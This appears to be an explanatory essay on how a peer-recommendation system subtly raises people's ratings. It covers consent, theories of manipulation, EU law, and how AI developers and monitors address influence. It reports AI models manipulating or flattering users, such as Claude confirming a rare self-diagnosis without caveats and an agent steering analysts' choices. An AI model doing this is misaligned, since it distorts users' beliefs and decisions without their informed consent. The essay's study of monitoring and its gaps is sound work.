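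A system can find the right correction by withholding some of its recommendations at random and comparing ratings made with and without them. This measures the influence without the selection problem, but doesn't reduce it for people who see the remaining recommendations. Adomavicius and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in their 2019 work by including some jokes without a displayed prediction. On average, people's ratings of these jokes differed from the system's hidden predictions by only 0.005 stars, which gave the researchers a baseline for the effect of displaying predictions.

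How much benefit participants lose depends on how long the system withholds the recommendation. If SocialMuse withheld it completely in a tenth of rounds, each participant would lose about a tenth of the benefit, or 0.046 new ideas per round. That is about four ideas for a group of 18 people over five rounds. If SocialMuse hid the recommendation only until participants had given their ratings, they could still use it to choose whom to follow, and the group should lose almost nothing.

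Withholding only a few recommendations makes the measurement less precise, because the comparison then rests on few ratings made without a recommendation. A study that hid SocialMuse's choice in a tenth of rounds would need about 1,000 participants to be as likely to detect an effect of 0.042 as a study that hid it in half of rounds with about 360 participants.

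## What consent to unnoticed influence would require

An operator that keeps showing recommendations while people rate could ask them to accept the influence. Baten and colleagues suggest that explainability and "proper consent mechanisms" could ease some of the concern about systems like SocialMuse. They don't describe a consent mechanism, but their experiment had simple forms of both consent and explanation. Every participant gave informed consent to the study, which a university ethics board had reviewed, and every recommendation came with a reason.

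The consent could hardly have covered the effect on ratings. The researchers knew of no earlier evidence that recommending a person makes their ideas seem more novel, so they could not have warned participants about it with any confidence.

The displayed reasons told participants why SocialMuse had picked a peer, but not how seeing the pick might affect their ratings. They may even have strengthened the effect, since "Recommended for better inspiration" is also a compliment. Baten and colleagues suggest that real platforms use similar features to "accentuate the stimulation benefits" of recommendations. Text that makes recommendations more effective is unlikely to protect people from their influence. To do that, an explanation would have to describe the influence itself, for example "People tend to rate ideas slightly higher when we recommend their author."

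### Consent to a system, an influence or an instance

A person who consents to use a system needs to know who runs it, roughly what it does, what information it uses and how to stop. SocialMuse's participants were free to ignore its advice. It is harder to judge whether they would have agreed to its use of their information, because the model's inputs included gender. A participant might welcome advice based on her ideas but object to advice based on her gender. Baten and colleagues urge designers to consider how such inputs relate to users' rights.

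Consent to use a system says little about its influence. Someone who agrees to use a map app hasn't thereby agreed to let it steer her past shops that pay for the traffic. To consent to a known type of influence, she needs to know its direction, its rough size, whom it benefits and how to avoid it. An honest notice for SocialMuse might read:

> When we recommend someone, people rate that person's ideas about 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. We don't yet know whether the recommendation causes this. You can choose to see recommendations only after you have rated the ideas.

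Consent to each instance could mean consent to seeing each recommendation or consent to each effect on a rating. The first is practical. A participant could, for example, click a button to reveal each recommendation, which would take five clicks over the whole experiment, one per round. Consent to each effect is impossible, because she would have to know that she was about to give the hamster bed a 4 instead of a 3. Nobody can tell her this, since the effect shows up only as an average over thousands of ratings.

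### Whether consent can cover an effect nobody can feel

People consent to effects that they can't detect. A patient can accept a drug that raises blood pressure by a point or two, even though she won't feel the difference. In a placebo-controlled trial, patients agree not to know which pill they are taking. Their consent is meaningful because they know what might happen, someone is measuring the effects, and they can leave the trial.

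A participant could consent to SocialMuse's influence on similar terms. But if she can't feel the effect, she can't tell when it has grown beyond what she agreed to. A redesign might raise it from 0.04 points to 0.12, and she would probably feel as comfortable rating as before. Somebody else has to keep measuring the effect, for example by hiding some recommendations at random, and ask for her consent again if it changes much.

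The notice could also become inaccurate once people read it, because the figure of 0.04 comes from people who had read no such notice. Warned raters may correct too little or too much, so the operator would have to measure the effect among people who had read the notice. The operator would also have to design the consent screen carefully, because its layout can influence people's choices too. If the box for "Show recommendations while I rate (recommended)" is already ticked, the operator is using a recommendation to get consent for the others.

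Even well-informed consent covers only the person who gives it. In the experiment, a participant's ratings didn't affect what her peers earned. On a site where ratings decide whose work wins a prize, a small boost for two recommended designers puts the other four at a disadvantage they never agreed to, even if the rater is happy with the arrangement. Collecting ratings before showing recommendations would protect the other four designers better than any notice to the rater.

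### When an influence becomes manipulation

Influence without full consent may still be harmless. Whether it is manipulative depends on what makes manipulation wrong, which philosophers and legal scholars disagree about.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The best argument for this account is the contrast with persuasion and coercion. A person who hears an argument can reject it, and a person who faces a threat at least knows why she is giving in. Someone under a hidden influence can't reject it or know why she is giving in to it, so she acts on another person's plan while believing it is her own.

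On this account, SocialMuse probably didn't manipulate anyone. People may not have noticed the effect, but the recommendations were in plain view and nobody designed them to raise novelty ratings, so there was no concealed attempt to produce it. A shop for design templates would come much closer to manipulation in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense if it found that the word "inspiration" raises ratings and started putting it beside whichever templates earn the most. Customers could still see the word, but the shop would be hiding why it was there.

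The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that manipulation need not be hidden. People often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. In his view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons for what she does. This explains why telling customers about a trick doesn't always make it acceptable. Even if the template shop admitted in a footnote that "inspiration" refers to its profit margin, Klenk could still call the label manipulative.

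Klenk's account is harder to apply to SocialMuse. Its recommendations gave participants a sensible way to find new ideas. The displayed reasons are easier to criticise, since two stock phrases stood in for dozens of inputs. But nobody was trying to change the ratings, and an account of how people try to influence others doesn't clearly apply to a side effect. An operator that knows about the side effect and could move the recommendation to the next page with almost no effort, but doesn't bother, is careless in the ordinary sense, whether or not this counts as manipulation.

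Klenk's account may also count too much as manipulation. A café that plays pleasant music isn't offering customers a reason to stay, yet few people would call the music manipulative. His defenders need to explain which influences ought to give people reasons and which can simply be pleasant.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, points out that people always choose in some setting. SocialMuse, for example, has to list six peers in some order, and people may treat the top one differently. Jesse and Jannach likewise note that no interface can present options entirely neutrally. Sunstein argues that it makes little sense to object to influence as such, and that we should ask whether a nudge makes people better off by their own standards, whether the designer is open about it and whether people can easily choose differently. He accepts that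 some nudges are manipulative because they don't sufficiently engage people's capacity to think for themselves.

SocialMuse does fairly well on these questions. It helped people produce more new ideas, people could ignore it, and the researchers published what they found, although publishing a paper is not the same as showing users a notice on the screen. The template shop does badly. Jesse and Jannach point out that, on a strict reading of Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a nudge has to benefit the person, so a device for selling people extras they don't need isn't a nudge. A shop may still advertise, but it can't defend its label by citing the benefits of nudging.

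Every display influences people somehow, so no page can be perfectly neutral, but that is a poor defence of an influence the designer could easily remove. SocialMuse has to show peers in some order, but it could shuffle the order for each participant so that no peer gains on average. A designer can easily leave recommendations off the rating page.

### What the EU's ban on manipulative AI covers

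The 2024 experiment took place in the United States, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for research. The law matters more for a company that might offer something like SocialMuse to European users. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system if all of the following are true:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
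- these aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not legally binding, describe subliminal techniques as working while a person "remains unaware of such influence, how it works, or its effects". Read broadly, this includes a plainly visible recommendation whose effect nobody notices. Most of the Commission's examples are narrower, such as images that flash by too quickly to see. But one is misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. A recommendation that made raters neglect the other four peers would be a very mild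 case of this.

A company running SocialMuse wouldn't need to settle what "subliminal" means, because its system wouldn't meet the later conditions. The European Commission says that material distortion involves a substantial impact "rather than a minor influence", and an extra point on one rating in 24 is minor. Rating a hamster bed 4 also doesn't cause anyone significant harm. The Commission gives the comparable example of a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match. It considers significant harm unlikely if the service avoids recommending too many depressing songs.

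The template shop could do more harm in total and still escape the ban. Suppose a million visitors each rate one recommended template. A rise of 0.042 means about 42,000 of them give it an extra point. If that point persuades a quarter of these visitors to buy a €10 template, the shop makes about 10,500 extra sales, worth €105,000, but no buyer loses more than €10. The Commission says the number of people affected and the cumulative effects matter when judging harm, but also that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. On that wording, the ban doesn't cover tiny individual losses, even when thousands of them add up to a large total.

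The Commission explains that the ban does not require intent and can apply when an AI system learns manipulative techniques from its training. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm.

Consent also matters in the Commission's guidelines. For example, the Commission does not consider a language-learning program manipulative for using subliminal techniques if the program is open about them and users freely agree. These users consent to a type of influence, since they could hardly approve each cue without noticing it. The Commission also says that an informed decision requires knowing, among other things, how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. SocialMuse's participants lacked that knowledge, but this is a legal problem only when the other conditions are met.

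Consumer law is a greater risk for the template shop. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. A misleading practice can breach it if it is likely to make an average consumer buy something she otherwise wouldn't. Even accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts her decision. The shop would find it hard to defend a label that offers "better inspiration" if it ranked the templates by profit.

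Regulators have little experience with the AI Act's ban. About a year after the ban began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced an enforcement action. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules on enforcing the ban apply only from August 2026. The report also says that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans yet, partly because they had few cases to learn from. The Commission plans to monitor how AI systems enable "dark patterns", interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices.

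### What the Digital Services Act requires of recommenders

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, deals with recommendations more directly. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 27 requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its recommendations, why they matter and how users can change them, if they can.

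Article 27 would require a European platform using SocialMuse to say that it compares people's ideas and looks at who follows whom, but not that people rate recommended ideas more highly. Like the reasons SocialMuse displays, the required information concerns how the system chooses recommendations, so a user could read all of it without learning that the recommendations might affect her judgement.

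Article 26 would help the template shop's customers if designers paid to be recommended, because the shop would have to mark those recommendations as advertisements and say who paid. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely, but it excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Those probably include much of what a shop does to sell things.

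The largest platforms must also offer a way of recommending that doesn't rely on profiling users, according to the law firm Freshfields. This might stop SocialMuse from matching peers to a participant's own ideas, but it wouldn't stop a recommendation from influencing her. Showing everyone the same list of the most popular peers could also raise novelty ratings.

These platforms must also assess systemic risks and give approved researchers access to data for studying them. This kind of disclosure is better suited to an effect that users can't feel. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) also stresses the role of oversight bodies in understanding the combined risks of recommender systems, and calls this "vertical transparency". A researcher with millions of ratings could easily detect a shift of 0.042, but she couldn't rule out a selection effect unless the platform showed or hid recommendations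 at random. A regulator also might not consider slightly generous novelty ratings a systemic risk.

### What developers tell their models to do

Unlike SocialMuse, a chatbot doing the same job could follow written principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

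OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Versions from 2025 prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agendas, for example through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis.

These rules work best against deliberate influence. Suppose a chatbot has learned in training that users respond well when it calls an idea "fresh". It uses the word for the ideas it recommends, and users rate those ideas slightly higher, though nobody intended this. The chatbot would disclose that it called an idea fresh, but it can't disclose the effect on ratings if neither it nor its developer has measured it. The agent in the trial with 50 analysts tended to favour the same options even without instructions to take sides, so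 a model can push many people the same way without anyone planning it.

Some of the wording in Anthropic's constitution could also cover unintended influence. The phrase "selective emphasis" might describe what the chatbot does, and the constitution also asks Claude to support people's ability to reason for themselves. A developer that took this aim seriously would look for unintended effects as well as forbid intended ones. But a model can't follow an instruction to avoid an effect it can't observe within a conversation.

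The EU's ban can apply to an unintended effect only if it is large and harmful, while the developers' rules can apply to a small effect, but mainly if the model is aiming for it. An effect that is both small and unintended, like SocialMuse's, therefore falls largely outside both.

### What monitoring for severe cases would miss

Developers could also look for influence in real conversations. Anthropic used an automated tool to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out purely technical conversations, then had a Claude model rate how far each remaining one might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, from "none" to "severe". They checked the model's ratings against human labels.

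| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

In one example of severe potential, Claude confirmed a user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease without caveats. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. These figures count conversations that could lead to harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what happened afterwards.

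A shift like SocialMuse's would probably fall below even the mild category. Suppose a designer asks Claude which of six ideas is the most original, and it answers sensibly, with a little praise. If the praise raises her rating by a point in one conversation out of 24, that conversation will look much like the other 23. The transcript doesn't show what she would have thought without the praise, so even a perfect reader couldn't identify that conversation.

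The filter could also remove relevant cases. It excluded coding help on the grounds that this kind of influence hardly matters there. That is reasonable when someone is fixing a bug, but the 50 analysts were working with a coding agent when its preferences changed most of their decisions. A filter might classify a conversation about choosing a statistical method as technical and exclude it.

Asking users whether they are happy wouldn't fill the gap. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual. The share fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or on messages that Claude had written for them. Some said they immediately regretted it, or that a message they had sent "wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them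 still rated their conversations favourably. People who give ratings may not be typical users, but the pattern is a reason not to treat approval in the moment as consent.

Many of these users had in a sense consented to each instance of influence. Anthropic found that they usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted the answer with little resistance. They knew that Claude was advising them, but they lacked a good idea of how the advice might change what they believed or did, which they would need to consent to a type of influence.

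Anthropic notes that its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying users over longer periods. Such studies should help detect growing dependence on Claude, but they would not reveal a shift as small as 0.042. A developer could find a shift that small only by varying its model's praise at random across many users. Until the developer has done this, it can't tell users what they would be consenting to.
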